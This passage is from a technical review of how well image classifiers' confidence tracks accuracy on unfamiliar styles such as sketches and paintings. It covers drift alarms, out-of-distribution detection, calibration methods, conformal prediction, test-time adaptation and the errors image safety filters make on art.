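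Tests on art also provide some evidence. Deng and colleagues fitted a line on damaged photographs of birds, then tested a ResNet-50 on watercolours, oil paintings, pencil drawings, stamps and cartoons of the same species. The result for the art was close to the line. In their ImageNet tests, the thresholded count and the difference of confidences both deviated from the line on ImageNet-Sketch.

That seems to contradict the small errors that Garg and colleagues found with thresholds, since both studies used a DenseNet-121. Temperature scaling may explain part of the difference. Deng and colleagues define the thresholded count using the network's raw confidence. In Garg and colleagues' study, the count without temperature scaling had a mean error of 3.9 points over four sets, so its error on the sketches alone could have been over 15 points.

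Measures of spread can mislead when classes are uneven. If a batch contains mostly horses, a classifier that answers "horse" most of the time is right, but the nuclear norm falls. In tests with uneven classes, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, while average confidence and the difference of confidences kept tracking accuracy. Few operators receive equal numbers of every class, and art collections are probably uneven too, so it makes sense to compute both kinds of measure and label some pictures when they disagree.

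A change in the mix of classes can also make mean confidence a poor estimate of accuracy. Suppose a classifier's "horse" answers have a mean confidence of 0.9 and its "guitar" answers 0.7, while 80% of each are right. If a batch has equal numbers of both answers, mean confidence matches accuracy. If nine tenths of the answers in a new batch are "horse", mean confidence rises to 0.88 while accuracy stays at 0.80. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) developed MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each class separately to avoid such errors and combines several confidence scores. It reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. Those tests mostly involved changes in how equipment records an image, such as a different scanner, so the gain may not carry over to paintings. Separate calibration corrects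 for the mix of classes, but it still needs labelled images from before the shift.

Sometimes an operator only needs to know which of several models will be most accurate on a new style. Deng and colleagues ranked large pools of models by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Measure | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | DomainNet |
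|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Ranking models by accuracy is easier than estimating the accuracy of each one, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change their order. Ranking is also easier when the pool includes both very weak and very strong models, so a high correlation over a large pool doesn't guarantee that the measure can pick the better of two good candidates.

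### Why no estimator works for every shift

Every method so far depends on an assumption that the operator can't check without labels. Garg and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Even an operator who knows everything about the labelled photographs and the new unlabelled images can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if some assumption about the shift determines how likely each label is for each new image.

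An invented example shows the difficulty. Of 100 labelled photographs, 50 show horses and 50 show dogs. There is grass in 45 of the horse photographs and 15 of the dog photographs. A crude classifier answers "horse" whenever it finds grass, so it gets 45 horses and 35 dogs right, an accuracy of 80%. In a new batch of 100 unlabelled pictures, 78 contain grass. At least two explanations fit:

- The chance of a horse in a picture with grass is still 75% (45 out of 60), and the chance of a dog in a picture without grass is still 87.5% (35 out of 40). This is covariate shift. Accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875, or about 78%.
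- The batch contains 80 horses and 20 dogs, and grass is as common with each animal as before. This is called label shift. The classifier gets 72 horses and 14 dogs right, so accuracy is 86%.

The unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only those pictures will give the same answer for both kinds of shift. It cannot be right for both, because the correct answer is 78% in one case and 86% in the other.

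Even if we assume covariate shift, we can't estimate a classifier's accuracy on art by reweighting labelled photographs, because almost none of them look like the new pictures. Any estimate for drawings therefore depends on an assumption about the classifier, such as that its overconfidence stays constant or that high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct answers stay in balance.

Garg and colleagues give a simple case in which their method fails. Their artificial classifier uses one reliable feature and one that is only sometimes correct. If the second feature becomes misleading more often and nothing else changes, the thresholded count still gives the correct accuracy. If the strongest values of the reliable feature disappear, the accuracy estimate is too high. Both changes are plausible for art, since brushwork can imitate the wrong texture and a loose sketch can weaken a useful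 outline. The method gave good estimates on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but those results come from particular networks and collections and don't guarantee that it will work for an operator with another style.

### How an alarm compares two windows

Raising an alarm is easier than making an estimate, because it only requires detecting a change. The operator stores the classifier's confidences on a reference set, such as 1,000 ordinary photographs, and compares them with its confidences on the most recent images, such as the last 64. Comparing whole distributions can reveal changes that don't affect the mean.

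A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value of confidence, the program computes the share of images below that value in each window, and then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 20% of the reference photographs and 50% of the recent images have a confidence below 0.6, the difference at that value is 0.3. For a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the program raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds

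1.36 × √[(n + m) / (n × m)]

where n and m are the numbers of images in the two windows. With 1,000 reference photographs and 64 recent images, the limit is 0.175, so a largest difference of 0.3 sets off the alarm. With only 16 recent images the limit rises to 0.34, and the same difference could be due to chance.

With a larger window, an operator can detect smaller changes but waits longer for it to fill. At one image a minute, 64 images take more than an hour. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared several ready-made tests on aerial photographs, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. A ResNet-18 classified 98.2% of the original photographs correctly, but only 84.4% of those from another source. The detection rate generally rose with window size, though with 16 images some tests already did well and others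 did poorly. These tests compared feature vectors rather than confidence. The confidence on a single photograph separated the two sources with an AUROC of only 0.72, which illustrates why alarms need many images.

The calculation above assumes that the whole recent window has changed. If paintings make up only a tenth of the uploads, a difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.03, and the operator needs around 2,000 recent images to detect it, along with a much larger reference window. So an alarm can easily miss a small but steady flow of art, even if the classifier misclassifies most of it.

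### False alarms and missed failures

An alarm can go off for a harmless change of style or stay silent while accuracy falls.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested alarms on 14 changes of data, using batches of 128 items and a false-alarm rate set at 5% for unchanged data. They counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. One harmful change, a new style in PACS, lowered accuracy by 27.9 points. The classifiers were models for tabular data, and for image sets such as PACS they received feature vectors from a separate image network.

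An alarm based on confidence went off for every batch in the new PACS style. It detected at least 96% of batches in six of the seven harmful changes and 74% in the other. But it also went off for 22% to 100% of batches in each of the seven harmless changes. It went off for every batch in one of these, a shift in census data, even though accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. None of the harmless changes involved art, so the study doesn't show how often a harmless new style causes an alarm.

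Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit on their own detector's false-alarm rate, which applies if new batches come from the same source as the reference batches and the settings are fixed in advance. With a 5% setting and 50 reference batches, the rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. A batch of easy clip art comes from a different source, so the limit doesn't apply, even if the classifier gets every picture right.

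They also prove that a detector looking only at the distribution of features can't track harm perfectly. Accuracy depends on how many images fall where the classifier makes mistakes, but such a detector also reacts to changes among images that the classifier gets right. Their own detector reacted to harmless changes less often than most of the alternatives, though it still gave false alarms on several data sets.

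The absence of an alarm is harder to study, because nothing prompts the operator to look. It is most likely when the new images lower confidence only slightly. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean of 64 images varies by about three points by chance, so a fall of less than six points is hard to detect. Accuracy could fall much further than that without setting off an alarm, especially if the network is badly overconfident on art. Recording the predicted classes may help, since a sudden rise in one class can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the confidences.

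When an alarm goes off, an operator can label a small sample to check whether the change is harmful. With 50 pictures chosen at random from the new batch, the margin of error on accuracy is at most about 14 points. That is enough to tell a minor loss from a collapse like that of ResNet-18 on sketches, but not to measure a loss of five points.

### Familiar objects that look unknown

Out-of-distribution detectors usually have a narrower task than these alarms, which is to flag only unknown classes and let a sketch of a familiar animal pass. But many react more strongly to the sketch than to an ordinary photograph of something unknown.

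*Full-spectrum* detection tests whether detectors respond to unknown classes or only to a change in appearance, by counting restyled and damaged images of familiar classes as known. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that earlier detectors were almost perfect on a standard test but much worse once it included such images. A score based only on simple statistics from the network's early layers was also almost perfect on the standard test. Detectors could therefore do well on that test by picking up a different appearance, without recognising an unknown class.

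*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger benchmark whose known images include ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and damaged photographs. It concludes that full-spectrum detection is a significant challenge for all the methods examined.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) separated the effects of style and class more carefully in *ImageNet-OOD*. They collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside the standard ImageNet list and removed ambiguous cases by hand. These photographs look much like ImageNet's own, but they show classes the classifier was not trained on. The first three columns of the table show the average chance, over 13 networks, that a picture of a known class scores as more familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. In the last column, the detector must instead rank correctly classified ImageNet-R images above both misclassified ones and photographs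 of unknown classes.

| Score | Known classes in photographs | Known classes in ImageNet-R | Known classes in ImageNet-Sketch | Right answers in ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Largest class score | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| ViM (features and class scores) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

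A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a restyled picture of a known one. Confidence does poorly at ranking the two correctly, and the newer scores do worse. An operator who used any of these scores to look for new kinds of objects would mostly find restyled pictures of known ones.

The last column shows why confidence can still be useful. Many renditions of known classes have low confidence because the classifier gets them wrong. Flagging them is a mistake if the aim is to find unknown classes, but correct if the aim is to find errors. Of the nine scores Yang and colleagues tested, plain confidence was the best at finding errors in every comparison.

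Several scores separated ImageNet's photographs from blurred, noisy or restyled ones even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and so had no basis for treating any picture as familiar. Enlarging an ostrich in one photograph lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%, and its answer stayed right. But by ViM's score, the photograph went from ranking above 99% of the unknown-class photographs to ranking above only 62%.

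Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a change of style. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that it should, because such changes can make a network's answers unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that people want a model to cope with mild changes, such as from handwritten to typed digits, and that using the model's uncertainty to signal them works against this goal. For an operator, whether to flag the change depends on the classifier's accuracy in the new style. If a network gets 20% of sketches right, a person needs to check nearly all of them, but if it gets 90% right, flagging every sketch would waste most of the reviewers' time.

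Better tests and detectors for unknown classes have since appeared. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-FS-X, which splits the classes of the restyled sets into known and unknown. Both groups contain similar styles, so a detector can't succeed by recognising style alone.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that relies less on how the parts of an object look and checks whether they fit together. In a test where the known images came from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, it reached an AUROC of 0.80, while earlier methods scored between 0.50 and 0.69. The full version processes about one image a second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline, so a million uploads would take one to two weeks instead of about three hours. A faster version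 processes 85 images a second, but its AUROC in this test was 0.68, no better than the best earlier methods.

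## Which repairs make confidence reliable on unfamiliar styles?

The repairs that work best on art need pictures in the new style, preferably with labels. An operator who has only photographs can lower a network's confidence, but has no good way to find out how far to lower it.

### Labelled photographs only

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. The operator divides all class scores by a number T, chosen to minimise the average of −ln p(correct class) on labelled photographs that the network did not train on. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

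An invented example shows why temperature scaling can fail on art. A network chooses between two classes, and its two scores always differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98. On photographs, 95% of its answers are right, so the best temperature T is 1.36, which lowers the confidence to 0.95. On sketches, only 60% are right, so T would need to be 9.9, a value that can't be worked out from the photographs.

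Dong and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered a ResNet-152's expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet-Sketch only from 64.3% to 62.8%. Fitting the temperature on several styles at once did not help much either. On PACS, they fitted it for a ResNet-50 using labelled pictures in three styles, then applied it to the fourth. ECE fell from 33.1% to 31.9% when the fourth style was paintings, and rose from 23.1% to 23.4% when it was sketches.

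Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. When Tu and colleagues fitted temperatures on half of ImageNet's validation photographs, the average ECE of the ImageNet-trained networks rose to 15%. A likely reason is that some of these networks were underconfident on photographs. The best temperature for such a network is below 1, which also raises its confidence on art, where it may already be confident enough.

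Temperature scaling worked much better on CLIP and related models. In the same experiment, the average ECE of 35 vision–language models fell to 5%, and the improvement held on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. This fits the earlier explanation that much of CLIP's overconfidence comes from a badly chosen scale factor, which a temperature corrects. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that the best temperature for a given CLIP model is about the same for different captions and test sets. It was around 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. Dividing the logits by 1.55 would lower the confidence on the earlier horse drawing from 0.95 to 0.87.

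Fitting one number takes little data. Tu and colleagues found that the error levelled off after 40 to 50 labelled images, even with 1,000 classes. Fitting on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 also reduced the error on ImageNet-R, so the classes did not have to match. They also fitted the number without real photographs, by having a language model write descriptions of each class and Stable Diffusion turn them into pictures. One picture per class was enough for the improvement on ImageNet-Sketch reported earlier, although one group of classes, Living17, still had an ECE of 12%.

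CLIP's advantage has limits. In a separate comparison, Tu and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were worse calibrated than unmodified CLIP models of similar accuracy. Most CLIP models were also trained on paintings and sketches, so these results don't show that a temperature fitted on photographs would work for a style missing from the model's training data.

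### Unlabelled pictures of the new style

An operator who has collected some unlabelled sketches can do much better. The table shows the ECE that Dong and colleagues measured for three networks on ImageNet-Sketch.

| Repair | Pictures needed | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-161 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% | 69.1% | 55.8% |
| Temperature scaling | labelled photographs | 62.8% | 68.3% | 53.7% |
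| TransCal | the same, plus unlabelled sketches | 60.1% | 58.4% | 32.7% |
| PseudoCal | unlabelled sketches | 17.3% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| Expectation consistency loss | labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches | 14.6% | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| Calibration with sketch labels | labelled sketches | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

TransCal uses labelled photographs to correct the classifier's confidence, giving more weight to those that resemble the new pictures. This weighting is the classical remedy for covariate shift. But so few photographs resemble sketches that a handful can get enormous weights and make the correction unstable. On PACS, TransCal roughly halved the ResNet-50's calibration error on paintings but didn't help on cartoons.

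PseudoCal blends pictures to create artificial examples that stand in for labelled ones in the new style. How well it works depends on how closely these examples resemble the real pictures.

Dong and colleagues' own method builds on the condition described earlier, that photographs and sketches with the same confidence have the same average chance of being classified correctly. The expectation consistency loss measures how far a network is from meeting this condition, and training then reduces it:

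1. Add a second output to the network and train it on the labelled photographs to estimate the chance that the network's answer is right. The rest of the network stays fixed during this step.
2. Run photographs and unlabelled sketches through the network and group both by confidence.
3. In each group, average the estimated chance of being right separately for photographs and sketches, and take the difference.
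4. Average these differences over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the sketches.
5. Train the network to reduce this average and its ordinary classification loss together.

As a formula, with r(j) for the average estimated chance of being right in group j,

loss = sum over groups j of [share of sketches in j] × |r(j, photographs) − r(j, sketches)|

Suppose the classifier's confidence is near 0.9 on 60% of the sketches. At that confidence, the estimated chance of being right is 0.9 for photographs and 0.5 for sketches. On the other 40%, its confidence is near 0.5, where the estimated chance is 0.5 for photographs and 0.3 for sketches. The loss is the average gap, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. Training can reduce it by lowering the confidence on the first group of sketches to 0.5, where photographs have the same chance of being right as those sketches.

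To make the training work, the method assigns each picture partly to several neighbouring groups, because a picture that jumped from one group to the next would give the program no gradual signal to follow. The program also keeps running averages from earlier batches, because a batch of only 100 pictures leaves few in each group.

The first step is the weak point because the second output learns only from photographs, so its estimates for sketches could be too high, like the original confidence. The loss would then be small even though the network was still overconfident. The large drop in ECE suggests that the estimates carry over at least partly. But when Dong and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and adapted them to photographed house numbers, the ECE was still 22% to 38% after the correction.

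The expectation consistency loss beat PseudoCal for all 15 combinations of network and style on PACS and ImageNet-Sketch, but by less than one percentage point in nine of them. So most of the gain over temperature scaling doesn't depend on this particular method. Accuracy hardly changed, though it rose by about one point on ImageNet-Sketch.

An ECE of 14.6% is still large for a network that gets few sketches right. If ResNet-152's accuracy on sketches were 20% and it were overconfident throughout, its mean confidence would have fallen from about 84% to 35%. That is a big improvement, but an operator who relied on the lower figure would still expect about 35 correct answers in every 100 sketches and get only 20.

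Labels for the sketches would remove most of the remaining error, judging by the last row of the table. Those figures may be too good, though. For ViT-L, Dong and colleagues report the same number and spread for photographs as for sketches, so one of the two could be a copying mistake.

All the methods that use unlabelled sketches require the operator to have pictures in the new style before relying on the confidence. A website that already receives many sketches can collect them, but it can't collect pictures in a style that hasn't appeared yet. A network adapted to sketches would also need adapting again for embroidery. Dong and colleagues also assume that the correct labels for a given picture stay the same, and they leave changes in the mix of classes to future work.

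### Preparing for an unknown style

An operator who has no pictures of the new style can make photographs harder to classify and calibrate on those. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added random noise to labelled photographs at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps to the level of guessing, and then fitted ordinary confidence corrections to the noisy photographs.

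The repairs included temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with a value from a rising, step-shaped curve. The table gives the mean ECE on ImageNet photographs with kinds of damage not used for fitting.

| Network | Temperature, clean photographs | Temperature, noisy photographs | Isotonic, clean photographs | Isotonic, noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
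| ResNet-50 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| VGG-19 | 4.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 13.5% | 7.4% | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 14.3% | 9.9% | 18.1% | 4.6% |

Fitting on noisy photographs improved isotonic regression for every ImageNet network, but its effect on temperature scaling was mixed, and for VGG-19 it doubled the error. Temperature scaling fitted this way also made calibration on clean photographs substantially worse. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem, probably because it fits a curve that can lower some confidences sharply and leave others alone, while temperature scaling adjusts them all with a single number.

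In one example, a ResNet misclassified a doormat as a handkerchief with confidence 0.91. The ordinary correction lowered this to 0.85, and a correction fitted on noisy photographs lowered it to 0.45.

Tomani and colleagues tested their repair on damaged photographs and ObjectNet, but not on art. It may do less for sketches, because it adjusts confidence with a curve, which can treat sketches and photographs differently only if their confidences already differ. The curve would probably do little to distinguish them for a network such as DenseNet-161, whose mean confidence on sketches probably stayed above 80%.

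*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* offers the broadest practical comparison, with 420 trained models and eight classification tasks. Only one task, DomainNet, involves art. In it, networks trained on real photographs classify clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. The other shifts include new medical scanners, new wildlife camera locations and unfamiliar animal breeds, so the paper's general conclusions rest mostly on non-artistic shifts.

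For a single network, the most effective repair was to add pictures of textures to the labelled photographs used for calibration, about one texture for every ten photographs. The textures are unrelated to the task, so the correction is fitted as if every class were equally likely for them. With temperature scaling, confident answers on textures raise the temperature T, which lowers confidence on every picture. This makes the network more cautious about unfamiliar pictures but underconfident on familiar ones, which explains why calibration on ordinary photographs often got worse.

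The study found no significant differences between the correction methods once it accounted for the added textures. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as Kim and Kwon's more elaborate method, which was designed for shifted images. Also adjusting the temperature according to a picture's distance from the training images helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

In 2022, Yu and colleagues instead used several kinds of labelled images to learn to predict a suitable temperature. The 2025 comparison calls this highly impractical because the operator needs all of these labelled images, and they must also represent future shifts.

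Changes to training can help too, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will. In the *PixMix* experiments described earlier, training on stylized photographs improved calibration on ImageNet-R only modestly, and blending pairs of photographs made it far worse. The best training method in the 2025 comparison combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probabilities over more classes. Without a correction after training, this method had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but with one, it had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

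Fine-tuning a large pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv2 gave better calibration than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can still make CLIP's calibration worse than that of the original CLIP.

Ensembles improved calibration under shift regardless of which correction was used. An ensemble averages its networks' predictions, so disagreement lowers its confidence. If three networks each give 0.9 to the same class, the average for that class is 0.9. If each gives 0.9 to a different one of three classes and 0.05 to the other two, the average is 0.33 for every class. Networks probably disagree more often on unfamiliar pictures, but an ensemble stays confident when all its members make the same mistake.

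Correcting each network before averaging worked better under shift, while correcting the average worked better on ordinary photographs. Texture pictures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence. Overall, the study recommends fine-tuning several pretrained models, applying temperature scaling to each on ordinary labelled images, and then averaging them.

### Sets of possible answers

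Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a single answer. The set is built to contain the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Papers call this rate "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer because "coverage" can also mean the share of answers an operator accepts.

*Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) compares several ways of building these sets. The simplest, thresholded prediction sets, uses labelled photographs to choose a cutoff and includes every class whose probability reaches it. With 999 photographs and a target of 90%, the cutoff must be low enough that at least 900 of their sets contain the right class. If the cutoff is 0.08 and a new picture gets 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for fox and 0.06 for dog, the set contains cat and fox. Adaptive prediction sets instead add classes from the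 most probable downwards until their combined probability reaches a total chosen in the same way.

The hit rate is guaranteed only if the new pictures come from the same population as the photographs used to find the cutoff. On ImageNet-Sketch, with a target of 90%, the hit rate was 64% for adaptive sets and 38% for thresholded sets. RAPS, a variant of adaptive sets that produces smaller sets, also reached only 38%. Smaller sets are more useful to a reviewer, but they are more likely to miss the correct label when the style changes.

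*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) also reports that conformal prediction missed its 90% target on nearly all alternative ImageNet test sets, and that adaptive sets were often too large to be practical. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) tested models including CLIP on four such test sets, among them ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Adaptive sets were the largest in every case and grew most as the images got harder.

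Yilmaz and Heckel repaired the hit rate with unlabelled pictures, using an idea related to the thresholded count of Garg and colleagues. Suppose the target hit rate is 90%, which permits a 10% miss rate. The program finds the confidence below which 10% of the sketches fall. If only 2% of the photographs fall below it, the program builds the sets as if the permitted miss rate on photographs were 2%, which makes the sets larger. It makes a second estimate from the high end of the confidence scale, where it finds the confidence that 10% of the photographs exceed. If only 3% of the sketches exceed it, the second estimate is 3%. The program uses the smaller estimate, here 2%.

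Yilmaz and Heckel's method closed most of the gap between the target and actual hit rates on natural shifts from ImageNet, and in some cases all of it. They prove that a version of the method works for a simple artificial shift, but note that no method can guarantee the hit rate for arbitrary new pictures without labels.

Even a correct hit rate may not help much on art. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on damaged photographs and ImageNet-R, and its method reached the target hit rate only with very large sets of possible classes. A reviewer who gets a hundred possible classes for a drawing learns little more than that the network can't identify it. An operator can still use that as a warning and send every picture with a large set to a person.

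### Adaptation that raises confidence

Some systems change the network itself as new pictures arrive. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) adapt a network to each batch without labels, in two ways. They recompute the means and standard deviations in its normalization layers from the new images, which addresses the mismatch with stored statistics described earlier. They also adjust the scale γ and the shift β in these layers to lower the entropy of the network's predictions:

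entropy = −[p(1) × ln p(1) + … + p(K) × ln p(K)]

Tent adapts a classifier by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which improved accuracy on damaged photographs. Lowering entropy usually means raising confidence. With two classes, for example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Tent therefore optimises a quantity that an operator may be monitoring, and without labels it can't restrict the increase in confidence to correct answers.

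Most of the evidence on how test-time adaptation affects confidence comes from damaged photographs. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent tripled the calibration error on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and that the error kept rising during adaptation even though the type of noise stayed the same. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that expected calibration error tends to rise as an adapted network becomes more accurate than the original. So an operator can't assume that confidence is still reliable because accuracy has improved.

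Confidence can also lose most of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) ran Tent through 50 rounds of 15 kinds of image corruption without resetting the network. After the last round, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58, little better than chance.

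Comparing the adapted network with the original did much better, with an AUROC of 0.89. This method measures how the probability of the original network's chosen class changes after adaptation. If the probability of "horse" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, for example, the answer is suspect. Wrong answers mostly lost probability, even though the training pushed each prediction towards higher confidence.

CLIP models have a similar problem with test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the caption wording for each picture. The usual version lowers the entropy of predictions averaged over altered copies of the picture. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that this lowers entropy for correct and incorrect answers alike. The paper's alternative raises entropy for incorrect answers and preserves confidence in correct ones.

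*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) introduces another method that limits calibration error, EATA-C. EATA-C had 65% less calibration error than its predecessor, EATA, on a vision transformer and 60% less on a ResNet-50. It was the only method in the comparison that reduced calibration error on both networks. On the transformer, two existing methods, MEMO and CoTTA, had expected calibration errors of 35.6% and 27.6%.

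Adaptation can also keep an alarm from going off. Suppose mean confidence is 0.80 on photographs and drops to 0.60 when sketches arrive, while accuracy drops to 40%. If adaptation raises accuracy to 45% and mean confidence to 0.78, an alarm that compares confidence with its level on photographs probably won't go off, although more than half of the answers are wrong. An operator who wants the gain in accuracy can base the alarm on the confidence of an unchanged copy of the network, but every picture must then go through both networks.

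## Do these findings hold for deployed safety filters and vision-language models?

Image safety filters are classifiers that label pictures "safe" or "unsafe". Websites run them on uploads, and developers of image generators run them on their generators' output, so the filters regularly process drawings, paintings and generated art. Published tests show that many filters make more errors on such pictures. But hardly any of these tests report confidence, so we mostly don't know whether operators could use low confidence to spot these errors.

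### Filters on web images and generated images

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 5,000 images from the web and 5,000 from a gallery of AI-generated images. They scored eight filters by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. The table shows results for sexual content.

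| Filter | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on web images and do worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and does better on them. As with CLIP, training on a kind of image seems to improve accuracy on it. GPT-4V and LLaVA are general models that answer in words, and they differ from each other in the same way, so the type of filter alone doesn't determine how well it does on generated images.

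Not all generated pictures are artistic, and they also differ from web images in noise and layout. Qu and colleagues found that many of the unsafe generated pictures that filters had missed showed nudity or violence in an artistic style. To test the effect of style alone, they made oil-painting versions of unsafe photographs at six strengths. Three filters generally classified fewer of these versions correctly as the style got stronger. The test used only 17 photographs, and the filters had classified all the originals correctly, so their accuracy could not improve.

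Qu and colleagues measured confidence only in a separate test, on pictures that the filters had classified correctly. Four filters tended to be less confident on generated pictures than on web images, though for NSFW_Detector the two were close. Confidence may therefore fall on unfamiliar pictures, but without measurements for wrong answers, we can't tell how well it separates them from right ones.

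Confidence also works differently with only two classes, because it can't fall below 0.5. If a filter gives a painting a 3% chance of being unsafe, its confidence in "safe" is 0.97. If the operator sends only pictures with intermediate scores for review, that painting won't be checked.

The drift towards a constant guess could make this worse. If 5% of a filter's training pictures were unsafe, that guess would be "safe" with confidence 0.95. An unfamiliar style that lowers confidence in a network with a thousand classes could therefore raise a filter's confidence in "safe". This is an inference from how ordinary classifiers behave, and none of these filter studies tested it.

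Later evaluations leave the same gap. *SafeVision* (2025) compares filters on accuracy, speed and the quality of their explanations, but not on confidence. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) takes sets of 1,000 images from generators with different safety controls and reports how many images each of four filters flagged, along with the judgement of five doctoral students.

| Judged unsafe by | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
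|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 48% | 15% | 13% |
| NudeNet | 30% | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| Q16 | 31% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43% | 51% | 13% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40% | 49% | 12% | 7% |

The two newer filters, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, flag about as many pictures as people did in the first two sets, but only about half as many in the fourth. A filter can match the human total and still make errors, for example by missing 50 unsafe pictures and flagging 50 safe ones. The results are not split by style, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from art.

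Training on relevant images can help. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on their own labelled images, half of which were AI-generated. It scored 0.68 on a separate set of 800 generated images, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4V.

### Artworks that platforms removed

The most direct evidence about art concerns nudity. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) uses 143 contemporary artworks that platforms removed between 2016 and 2023. Almost 80 artists reported the removals to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against online censorship of art. Instagram removed 80 of the works and Facebook removed 22, while the platform was unknown for 53. Some works are counted under more than one platform.

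Riccio and colleagues treat all 143 removals as mistakes because they believe platforms should not censor artistic nudity. Platforms keep their moderation systems secret, so it isn't known how many of the decisions came from a program rather than a person. The researchers therefore ran three publicly available filters on the removed works, on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on 3,043 pornographic images.

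| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed artworks | 35% | 48% | 22% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8% | 36% | 7% |
| Pornographic images | 96% | 95% | 72% |

Private Detector flags the least art, but it also misses more than a quarter of the pornography, so it is mainly more permissive. All three filters agreed on 63% of the WikiArt nudes and only 42% of the removed works.

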